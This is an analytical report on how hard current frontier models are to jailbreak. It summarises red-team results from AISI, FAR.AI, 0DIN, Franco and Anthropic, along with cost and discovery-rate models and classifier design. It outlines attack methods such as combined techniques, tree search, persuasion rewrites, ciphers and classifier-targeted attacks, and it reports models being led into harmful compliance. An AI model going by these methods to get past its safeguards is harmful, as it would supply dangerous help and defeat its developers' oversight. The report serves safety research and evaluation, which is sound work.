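SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against GPT-5 and scored the model at 13.6% for safety when its system prompt had no safety instructions. With a basic set of instructions, the score rose to 57.1%. The firm called the raw model "nearly unusable for enterprise" and rated the older GPT-4o as more robust, whereas OpenAI's own results on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, put the two models about level. Unlike StrongReject, SPLX also measured "business alignment", on which the raw model scored 1.7%, and a chatbot can embarrass a business in many ways unrelated to weapons. The rise in the safety score also suggests that the customer's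 own instructions mattered a great deal, so the lower score is a poor guide to products whose builders have written safety instructions.

### The dispute over Fable 5

Outsiders could not tell whether Pliny had jailbroken Fable 5, because neither side published enough evidence. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it had reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards. The review covered much more than a few screenshots, but only Anthropic could see the records. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* noted that neither the claim nor the denial had been independently verified.

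When a request touched on a sensitive area such as cybersecurity or biology, Fable 5's safeguards passed it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Professional testers could not readily tell which of the two had answered, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. A jailbreaker could therefore have honestly mistaken an answer from Opus 4.8 for one from Fable 5, which would fit Anthropic's statement that some of Pliny's outputs came from another model. The same difficulty left outsiders with no easy way to check that statement.

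Pliny probably got past some of the model's conversational refusals, since Anthropic more or less conceded this. There is no public evidence that he got past the classifiers on the subjects they were built to cover. At the end of June, Anthropic wrote that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were minor and that nobody had found a universal one. But the public had been able to use the model for only three days by then, because Anthropic had withdrawn it on June 12.

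Much of the coverage left out these doubts. Two weeks after the release, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction on creating cyberattacks "was bypassed within days", without mentioning that Anthropic denied it. Others credited Pliny with the withdrawal. Hall wrote in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (2026) that Pliny's viral post had put the model "on a regulator's desk". This contradicts Anthropic's timeline, in which the government acted after it learned of the Amazon report.

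The Amazon bypass, which came within three days of release, is the better documented of the two. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and accepted that the technique had got past a safeguard. It also found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The bypass therefore gave an attacker little that other models couldn't already provide.

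### Who looks for jailbreaks, and why do they publish them?

Pliny is the best known of the hobbyists. According to Gülen, by August 2025 he had spent about a year and a half jailbreaking nearly every major OpenAI release within hours or days. His public collection of jailbreak prompts had more than 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by then. He and a colleague, John V, lead BT6, a group of 28 hackers. The notes to their podcast interview, Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), describe the group as devoted to "radical transparency" and open-source AI security, and say the pair refuse to "lobotomize" models in the name of safety. Pliny seems to be motivated more by principle and reputation than by prize money. He turned down a jailbreaking challenge from Anthropic, and when OpenAI offered $500,000 in a contest to find new risks in GPT-OSS, he posted his jailbreak publicly, which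 probably hurt his chances of winning.

Copying a jailbreak prompt takes no skill once its inventor publishes it. This weakens an objection from one reader of Schneier's blog, who doubted that Pliny's successes matter much because Pliny seemed to need his whole toolbox of tricks and far more experience than ordinary users have. The objection is reasonable for a jailbreak that only its inventor can use.

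Security firms have a commercial reason to be first to report a bypass. Companies deploying chatbots for customers may pay for testing or extra protection, and a headline about the newest model helps advertise both. Hall's article, published by the bug-bounty company 0DIN, carries advertisements for 0DIN's scanning product. Such firms' results can still be accurate, and Hall gives Anthropic considerable credit. But firms choose which results to publish and how to describe them, and customers are more likely to buy extra protection if the model looks bad without it.

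Bounty hunters look for jailbreaks to earn money. 0DIN pays for reported jailbreaks according to their severity, and OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The remaining jailbreakers are academics, nonprofits and government testers, who are the most likely to measure how reliably a jailbreak works.

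Some people also jailbreak models to do harm, and they don't announce it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so they can get help fixing weapons and designing explosives, and that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. The public record therefore gives only an upper limit on how long a model's safeguards stayed intact.

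Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers are partly to blame when someone who finds a dangerous flaw posts it on the social network X instead of telling them. As of August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a definite way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta either excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or had no such programme. At Google, a researcher could press the thumbs-down button under an answer and mark it as unsafe, but could not explain the technique and got no acknowledgement. Barton-Cooper, who works at the AI safety research programme MATS, found a universal jailbreak himself. In October 2025 he emailed SpaceXAI's safety address with redacted evidence that its model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and he received only an automated reply.

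The two labs that accept reports about weapons of mass destruction require researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss even jailbreaks it has fixed, unless the company consents. A researcher who finds a technique that works on several companies' models may not be allowed to warn the others. In ordinary software security, someone who finds a flaw typically gives the company a few months to fix it before publishing. Anthropic moved towards this practice after the trouble over Fable 5. Its programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model requires no non-disclosure agreement, and researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with the company, but it doesn't pay them.

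In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal technique but withheld it for disclosure, which was closer to software security practice than his usual posts. Withholding it was safer than publishing a prompt anyone could copy, but it meant outsiders could not check how many models the technique worked on, whether the answers were accurate, or whether a developer had later fixed it. The claim is not in the table because it rests on Pliny's word until a developer or an independent tester confirms it.

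### Why do old techniques work on new models?

Attackers usually start on a new model by trying what worked on earlier ones and adjusting it. According to Gülen, Pliny used the same basic approach on GPT-OSS as he had on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Techniques also carry over between companies. The attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, for example, also worked on its competitors. Much of the work behind a release-day jailbreak may therefore have been done months earlier.

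0DIN runs every new model through its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks as soon as the model comes out, according to Hall. It found that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7. The count fell to 91 for its successor, Opus 4.8, and then to 11 for Fable 5.

The eleven bypasses worked within hours of Fable 5's release and required no new research. Hall considers eleven a low number for a new flagship model and credits Anthropic for it. He also calls it a minimum, because Anthropic withdrew the model before 0DIN had finished testing.

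The fall from 91 to 11 is large but hard to interpret. The figures aren't success rates, because Hall gives neither the size of the catalogue nor the number of jailbreaks his team had tried on Fable 5 before the withdrawal. He also doesn't describe what the eleven produced. Some of the eleven might have worked on Opus 4.8, where 91 of the catalogue's jailbreaks succeeded, after the safeguards had moved the conversation there. If so, Fable 5 did even better than the count suggests.

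Developers can also replay old attacks before release and train the model or its classifiers to stop them, which probably explains part of the improvement. This training works less well against new combinations of old attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that FAR.AI found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models it tested, just by combining simple techniques already public. It found none in the other two, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-5.6 Sol result doesn't contradict the UK AI Security Institute's, since combining simple public techniques could easily miss a jailbreak that took experts to devise.

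### Why doesn't testing before release find them all?

An OpenAI spokesperson told SC Media that red-teaming GPT-5 had taken about 5,000 hours, which is roughly two and a half years of full-time work for one person. After release, 10,000 people who each spend half an hour trying to trick the model will match that total, possibly in an afternoon.

A simple model from software reliability theory, which Brady, Anderson and Ball set out in 1999 and Anderson applied to security in 2002, helps to show why the extra searching matters so much. Suppose a system has many flaws, some easy to find and some very obscure. Testers find the easy ones early and the developer fixes them, so each remaining flaw takes longer to find than the last. But there are a great many obscure flaws, so the testers never quite run out. Under fairly general assumptions, after *t* hours of searching new flaws turn up at a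 rate of

*k*/*t* per hour

where *k* is a constant that depends on how many flaws the system has.

One way to derive this is to give each flaw its own chance λ of being found in any hour. After *t* hours, the flaw is still undiscovered with probability e^(−λ*t*), so it adds λe^(−λ*t*) to the current rate of discovery. Now suppose that the flaws are spread evenly over a logarithmic scale of difficulty, with *k* of them for every factor of e (about 2.7) in λ. Adding up their contributions gives

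∫ λe^(−λ*t*) × (*k*/λ) dλ = *k* ∫ e^(−λ*t*) dλ = *k*/*t*

with both integrals running from zero to infinity.

To get the number of new flaws that the public finds, add up the rate over the hours they spend searching. If testers spent *T* hours before release and the public spends *H* hours afterwards, the expected number is

*k* × ln((*T* + *H*)/*T*)

With 5,000 hours of testing before release and 10,000 public hours on the first day, the number of first-day discoveries comes to *k* ln 3, or about 1.1*k*. Doubling the testing to 10,000 hours lowers this by a little over a third, to *k* ln 2, or about 0.69*k*. Halving it would take about 13,700 hours of testing in total.

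A headline needs only one discovery, and here the value of *k* matters a lot. If discoveries happen independently of each other, the chance that the public finds at least one flaw on the first day is

1 − (*T*/(*T* + *H*))^*k*

| *k* | Chance of a find on day one after 5,000 hours of testing | After 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 7% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 97% |

Narrow jailbreaks are common, so their *k* should be high, and doubling the testing would hardly change the chance that someone finds one on the first day. If *k* is 5 and the public's hours are spread evenly over the day, the chance that someone has found one reaches 50% in under two hours. Universal jailbreaks are much rarer. If their *k* were 0.1, nobody would find one on the first day of most releases, even if someone had used a narrow jailbreak to get a Molotov cocktail recipe and posted it by midday.

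The formula also predicts that discoveries will be most frequent just after release. If the public put in another 10,000 hours on each of the second and third days, it would find about 0.51*k* new flaws on the second day and about 0.34*k* on the third. Public interest also fades, so the real drop may be steeper.

This calculation is illustrative and not fitted to data. The 5,000 hours is OpenAI's figure, but the 10,000 public hours and the values of *k* are invented. The formula assumes that the public continues where the testers stopped. Many users will repeat attacks that the testers had already tried, which makes their hours less productive, while others will be more productive because they bring languages, expertise or odd ideas that no tester had. The formula also assumes that the developer completely fixes every flaw it learns about. That is optimistic even for ordinary software, and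 Anthropic says that jailbreaks are generally harder to find and patch than software flaws. A fix that stops one wording may leave a close variant working, which would give the public an easier starting point than the formula assumes.

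## How hard is it to jailbreak a current model, and what does an attacker get?

A universal jailbreak can take a few minutes or many hours of expert work, depending on the model and what the attacker wants. First-day jailbreak claims are weak evidence of how hard a model is to break, because nobody records how many people tried or for how long. In a controlled test, testers choose the forbidden requests beforehand and count the time, money or attempts a successful attack takes.

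### How long do experts need?

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to jailbreak AI systems. Its best-known comparison used requests for help with biological misuse to test two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed only 10 minutes to find and apply a public technique that worked on the first system. For the second, the expert had to invent a new universal jailbreak, which took over seven hours, or about 40 times as long. The two attacks worked about equally well. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a jailbreak like the second.

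This is real progress, but the factor of 40 is a loose measure of it. Davies, who presented the comparison, called expert time "a pretty rough metric". The seven hours include the time spent inventing the jailbreak, but the 10 minutes don't, because that attack used a public technique that someone else had invented. If someone published the seven-hour jailbreak, the next attacker might also need only minutes.

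The subject of the request matters just as much. One model took Davies's team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies thinks this is why public reports seem to conflict. A system card can accurately describe strong protection against biological misuse, and users can still post toxic output from the same model soon afterwards. Difficulty also varies by company. With the same biological requests, one recent model took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and another company's took about five hours. Even within a well-defended subject, the UK AI Security Institute found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

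By the end of 2025 the Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Davies said his team at the Institute developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. A new model that takes as many hours to jailbreak as an old one did may therefore be better defended.

The Institute's testers also get help that an outsider doesn't. When they tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, the company gave them unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the monitors that check for dangerous content. It also switched off some protections and enforcement so the testers could attack one part of the system at a time. A criminal with the same skills would have none of this help and would risk losing their account, so the hours the testers spent probably understate the effort an outsider needs.

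### GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra

The Institute's 2026 results mostly concern cyberattacks. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, the Institute spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided, even when the model was carrying out tasks over many turns, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied kept the Institute from checking whether the final ones worked. OpenAI's biological safeguards did better in separate tests. Experts who kept trying could get past the model's trained refusals, but a classifier caught the important jailbreaks. OpenAI reported that the final system blocked all the severe jailbreaks that testers had verified.

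In each round of testing on GPT-5.6, the Institute reported its jailbreaks and OpenAI strengthened the system before the Institute attacked it again. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the testers found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. The hours that news reports gave for GPT-5.6 Sol were therefore the testers' working time, not time since the model's release. Some of the jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks the Institute had reported, but the Institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

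The testers had a lot of help here too. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy it applied, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI doesn't give times for the separate rounds, so outsiders can't tell whether each was harder than the last. The results show that more universal jailbreaks remained after several had been fixed. The times of six hours for GPT-5.5 and seven for the earlier system aren't directly comparable, because one is for cyberattacks and the other for biology, so they don't show that progress stopped.

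OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, has no published figure in expert hours. OpenAI describes it as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. OpenAI reports that in its own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI presents these figures as evidence of better training, so they probably describe the model's refusals more than the whole product. If there were no other safeguards, 8.5% would be a high success rate for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

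### How much does an automated search cost?

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues measured the difficulty of jailbreaking in dollars for FAR.AI's leaderboard. From their catalogue of 67 simple techniques, they assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They tested the combinations on 360 requests, spread evenly over five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half were for specific technical information with few innocent uses, and the other half were less technical and more openly malicious.

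Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so weak ones were dropped early. Each combination was first tested on eight requests in a domain. If it succeeded on at least four, it was tested on another 24, and had to succeed on half of them to continue. The remaining combinations were tested on all 72 requests, and those that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks for that domain.

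| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost per find, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | No find |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | No find |

The results in the expert column are more worrying. The red-teamer had not tailored the combinations to either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet 77% were universal in at least one domain on Grok and 46% were on Gemini. Someone with that experience would hardly need to search, because most of their first ideas for Grok would work in at least one domain. Neither method found anything in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or in the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

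Three automated graders decided whether each answer complied with the request, was relevant to it and contained enough of the harmful content. To check the graders, the researchers labelled 600 answers by hand. The graders had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the counts in the table are more likely to be too low than too high. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate, so the results measure how easily a model complies, not how much it would help someone build a weapon.

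Even in the two weak models, the random search found no universal biological jailbreak. The expert's combinations produced none in Grok 4.5, although they had produced ten in Grok 4.3. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* claims that $58 bought an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked "across every domain we tested". The technical results don't support this claim for biology, at least by FAR.AI's own standard for a universal jailbreak.

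FAR.AI had already helped the companies behind the two strongest models find and fix flaws in earlier models. This may have prepared them for FAR.AI's style of attack, although Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on layered defences. Before publishing, FAR.AI sent the developers an unredacted version of the report so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards.

### How is the cost estimated?

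The average cost per find is FAR.AI's total spending on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That works out to total spending of roughly $3,700 on Grok 4.5 (63 finds at $58 each) and about $5,000 on Gemini (18 finds at $278 each). But a real attacker may need only one jailbreak, and the average is misleadingly low when many of the finds are slight variations on the same trick.

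Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who goes through the combinations in random order and stops at the first universal one. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests and discards it unless at least four succeed. The survivors go through a longer test, which brings the total to 103 requests. With that many, a jailbreak that really works 85% of the time has an 80% chance of passing, while one that works only 75% of the time has at most a 5% chance. The expected cost is

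cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*N* / *W*) × *R*

Here *c* is the average price of one attempt, *s* is the share of combinations that pass the first test, *N* is the number of combinations in the pool, and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests. *R* corrects for near-duplicates. It equals 1 when the successful combinations are all different and rises as they become more alike.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt costs 5 cents and 10% of combinations pass the first test. The attacker then makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination, which costs about 88 cents. If 20 out of 1,000 combinations would pass both tests, the attacker expects to try 50 combinations, for about $44. If the successes are similar enough to make *R* = 2, the estimate doubles to about $88.

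With this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Neither range includes biology, because the search found nothing there. An attacker who skips the short first test pays much more, up to $954 for Grok and about $6,200 for Gemini.

The choice of method can change which domain looks weakest. FAR.AI's announcement puts the cost of a cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5 at $24, the lowest of any domain for that model. In the second estimate, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which the search succeeded. This may be because many of the cyber jailbreaks resembled each other, which only the second method takes into account. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

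When a search finds nothing, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. That would be too strong a conclusion, because 1,000 failures don't prove that the next combination will fail too. If a share *p* of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of missing every time would be

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e^(−1000*p*)

This falls to 5% when 1000*p* is about 3. The researchers can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about three combinations in 1,000 work, and that an attacker would have to try at least 334 on average to find one that works. Substituting 3 for *W* gives a minimum cost of $14,200, according to the report.

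This $14,200 minimum depends heavily on the size of the experiment, so it is not the price of breaking Fable 5. Ten times as many failures would raise it about tenfold without any change in the model. The minimum is also the same for every model and domain in which the search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5, even though the companies charge different prices, and it doesn't change if the attacker skips the short first test.

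The minimum also applies only to a random search with FAR.AI's tools. An expert who charged a hypothetical $200 an hour and took ten hours to jailbreak GPT-5.6 Sol would cost $2,000. Few people have the Institute's skills or its access to OpenAI's systems, but its results show that a good attacker has better options than trying combinations at random. FAR.AI presents the dollar figures as a way to compare models for attackers who lack its tools, not as absolute prices.

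### Can a newer version be easier to jailbreak?

Improvements don't always carry over to the next release. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, compared Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and a later update, Fable 5.1. Its 7,826 requests were much more varied than FAR.AI's and covered ten categories, including malware and child exploitation but also copyright infringement, insults and bad medical advice.

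Another AI model, with its refusals removed, wrote the attacks. Two kinds of attack ran in full against all three Claude models. In a tree search, the attacking model tried several versions of a request, read the replies and developed the most promising versions further. In a persuasion attack, it rewrote the request once, without feedback, and sent it. Five AI judges from different companies reviewed each apparent success, which counted only if at least four agreed that the answer was harmful.

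| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, success rate | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion, success rate | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks, success rate | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Both attacks, cybersecurity requests only | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Share of attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

Fable 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by 3 percentage points, but Fable 5.1 then lost 5.5 points, which left it worse than Opus 4.8. The losses were uneven across topics. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 45.6% of the time for requests about psychological manipulation, but still only about 1% of the time for cybersecurity requests. Fable 5.1 also did better than Fable 5 on child safety against tree search attacks. The update therefore seems to have weakened the model mostly outside cybersecurity, the area Anthropic had defended most visibly in Fable 5.

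Part of Fable 5's lead came from attempts that got no reply. When Franco counted only the attempts that got one, tree search succeeded at fairly similar rates on Opus 4.8 (10.1%), Fable 5 (9.7%) and Fable 5.1 (12.1%). Success rates for persuasion still differed widely, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% respectively. The original figures are the fairer measure of protection, because an empty reply still stops an attacker. But a model can also get good figures by blocking too much, and a test made up entirely of harmful requests can't measure how many harmless users the model turns away.

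The tests of Fable 5.1 came later and used a newer attacking model, which might simply have written better attacks. This seriously complicates the comparison with Fable 5. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised all the success rates, whereas the rate for persuasion attacks rose enormously, the rate for tree search rose much less, and child safety improved. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a persuasion attack depends entirely on how well the attacker writes one message, so a better writer might help most there. Rerunning the Fable 5 tests with the newer attacker would answer the question, but Franco has not done so and treats the size of the loss as uncertain.

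The security company 0DIN's count of old jailbreaks that still worked also fell sharply, from 91 on Opus 4.8 to 11 in its unfinished tests of Fable 5. In Franco's tests, successes with fixed disguises, such as ciphers and stock role-plays, fell from 80 to 17 in about 47,000 attempts on each model. Both falls are proportionally much larger than the one for tree search, from 8.5% to 5.0%, as one would expect if developers mainly learn to block attacks they have already seen. Neither set of fixed attacks has a result for Fable 5.1, so it is unclear whether the update also became more vulnerable to old tricks.

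### Why can a model pass one test and fail another?

The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing, while FAR.AI found none in 1,500 combinations. This is probably mainly because FAR.AI chose its attacks in advance, whereas the Institute's experts could change theirs after every failure. FAR.AI left out methods that adapt to the target because they cost too much to run at this scale.

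The two groups also ran somewhat different tests. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of July 13, after OpenAI had worked on the jailbreaks the Institute had reported. FAR.AI sent ordinary chat messages, sometimes with scripted follow-ups, and gave the model no tools. Some of the Institute's jailbreaks kept working through long tasks, in which a model has many more chances to go wrong.

The word "universal" has no fixed meaning either. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on three quarters of the requests in a single domain, even if it fails completely in the other four. OpenAI asked its private testers for attacks that worked on multiple examples, as a first filter before trying them on longer tasks. An attack that works on 60% of chemical requests could pass that filter, but FAR.AI would not count it as universal. Franco would record a 60% success rate, since that study didn't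 look for universal jailbreaks.

This also explains how Fable 5 could get a clean result from FAR.AI and still give 620 answers that Franco's judges confirmed as harmful. FAR.AI looked for a reusable way to get help with weapons or cyberattacks. Franco counted individual successes on a much wider range of subjects, many of them far less dangerous.

Some tests cover only part of the defence. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, yet none of FAR.AI's combinations was universal against it. The attacks were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable. FAR.AI also attacked the service that customers use, where OpenAI's classifiers probably stopped some answers that the model alone would have given.

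When tests disagree, a failure is usually stronger evidence than a pass. If one competent tester finds a universal jailbreak, that version of the system had one, even if other testers missed it. A pass means only that one kind of search, on one set of subjects, didn't find a jailbreak. Passes are still useful for comparing models. An attacker who relies on copied tricks would have a much harder time with Fable 5 than with Grok 4.5.

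### What can a jailbroken model still do?

An attacker needs correct answers as well as compliant ones. Jailbreaks often hide a request in codes, role-play or long instructions, which can distract the model and make its answers worse. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. It would help defenders if stronger safeguards forced attackers to use more complicated jailbreaks that produced worse answers.

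Anthropic's *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* tested whether jailbreaks make a model less capable, using 28 jailbreaks and five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers, including people who had submitted them to Anthropic's bug bounty. Nineteen jailbreaks relied on ciphers. The researchers applied each jailbreak to harmless multiple-choice questions from five scientific tests, mostly in biology, and compared the scores with the model's scores without a jailbreak. Because an attacker would choose wording that gets good answers, the researchers also tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score for each jailbreak and test.

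When jailbroken, the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance, while the strongest, Opus 4.6 with its reasoning set to maximum, lost only 7.7%. A 7.7% loss would take a model that normally answers 60% of questions correctly down to about 55%. At this setting, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 still beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. An attacker may therefore get more from a jailbroken leading model than from an unjailbroken model one step down.

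The loss also depended on the task, averaging 12.0% across the models on the test that relied most on recalling biological facts and 21.8% on the one that needed the most reasoning. Jailbreaks that added more text tended to cause larger losses. The researchers suggest that a complicated jailbreak uses up some of the capacity a model needs for multi-step reasoning, but they didn't test this. The link to reasoning is tentative because there were only five tests.

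Averages also understate what a skilled attacker can get, because such an attacker will use the best jailbreak available. One automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, targets the classifiers and leaves the question unchanged. On the three Claude models that had Anthropic's classifiers, it got 92–100% of a set of 25 harmful biology requests past them and lowered performance by less than 5%. Most of the other jailbreaks rarely got past the classifiers, and some complicated ciphers that did reduced the model's ability by about a third. Defenders can't rely on evasion making the model's answers worse if even one attack avoids that loss.

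OpenAI found the same thing for cyberattacks. It used over 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI reported that with blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards running, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI made further fixes. The jailbreak hardly affected the model's ability, so nearly all of the protection came from blocking. The Institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 also appeared to leave its abilities intact on public tests of offensive hacking.

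Jailbreaks may still reduce performance more on long tasks in some cases. In a preliminary experiment, Anthropic had a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals carry out a task as an agent, and a selection of jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because Anthropic's figure is an average over several jailbreaks, while OpenAI's is for the best jailbreak found in a very large search. Anthropic's study was also limited to Claude models older than Fable 5, and it assumed that performance on harmless biology questions reflects performance on harmful ones. The study nevertheless advises developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when they argue that it is safe to release. This advice is more credible because it rules out an argument Anthropic could have used for its own products.

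A jailbreak cannot give an attacker abilities the model lacks. OpenAI assessed that GPT-5.6 Sol could find software flaws and write parts of an exploit, but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. OpenAI also says that serious cyberattacks take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. It argues that if each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the effort required of the attacker grows exponentially.

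That is true only if a single failure ends the attempt. Suppose a jailbreak works on 75% of requests, FAR.AI's threshold, and an attack needs 20 answers. The chance of getting all 20 without a failure is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. But if the attacker can repeat failed requests, and each try has the same chance of success, getting all 20 takes only about 27 requests on average. Some requests may fail every time, and each failure gives the company another opportunity to notice the account. How useful the jailbreak is therefore depends largely on how quickly the company reacts to failed requests.

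## What do labs do before release to make bypasses harder?

A lab may spend weeks or months preparing a major model for jailbreakers. It trains the model against known attacks, builds classifiers to catch what the model lets through, decides how strict those classifiers should be, and then searches for weaknesses and fixes them. The steps overlap, and companies rarely publish how long each one takes. Outside firms spent just over a month trying to jailbreak GPT-5.6 before its release. Anthropic released Fable 5 about two months after giving Claude Mythos Preview, its first model of the same class, to a small group of cyber defenders, and worked on the safeguards in between.

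### Training the model against attacks

Ordinary refusal training mostly uses plainly worded requests, and adversarial training adds disguised ones. An attacker, either a person or another AI model, finds prompts that get past the model's refusals, and the developer trains the model to refuse them. The process then repeats with the retrained model.

OpenAI has automated the search for attacks with GPT-Red, a model it built to break other models and keeps for internal use. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the model trains by reinforcement learning alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red is rewarded when it makes a defender fail, and the defenders are rewarded for resisting the attack while still finishing their original task. Without that second requirement, a defender could score well by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI gave it about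 as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Over about six months, earlier versions had helped train every production model since GPT-5.3.

Most of GPT-Red's published results concern prompt injection. OpenAI tested it against GPT-5.1 in scenarios copied from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human attackers. Its direct prompt injections worked only 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks. But Sol was easier to jailbreak than to prompt-inject, according to the tests that OpenAI later used for GPT-6 Astra. For Astra, OpenAI improved the training against jailbreaks in biology and cybersecurity. The table shows the share of jailbreak prompts that each model refused with the outer safeguards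 switched off.

| Subject of the request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The comparison exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI had told the attacker models that wrote these prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so Sol was bound to do badly. Astra's own scores are more informative, because half the prompts in each row came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts overall, so it must have refused at least 83% of those from the unfamiliar attacker, even if it refused all the others. Astra also did better than earlier models in longer conversations, against attackers that adapted their tactics to its replies and were quite different from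 those in its training.

The training made Astra slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests about biology. In OpenAI's tests of the model alone, Astra refused 2.2% of them, compared with 1.1% for Sol. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested the models with their safeguards on and found a larger increase, from 1% for Sol to 4.7% for Astra. Astra also refused more of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, 82.9% compared with 66.2% for Sol.

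### What classifiers read, and how they learn

A safety classifier can read the user's request, the model's answer, or the model's internal activity. An input classifier reads the request and can block it before the model answers, but an attacker may evade it by scattering the harmful parts through a long, otherwise harmless text. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway, but if the attacker gets the model to answer in veiled terms, the answer may look harmless to a classifier that doesn't also read the request.

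Anthropic starts training these classifiers with a written list of content to allow and content to block. It calls the list a constitution and the classifiers Constitutional Classifiers. A language model uses the list to write many example conversations, some allowed and some forbidden, and the developers fine-tune a smaller model to tell them apart.

After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a detailed version of the list for that model's cybersecurity classifiers. It has four categories.

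| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
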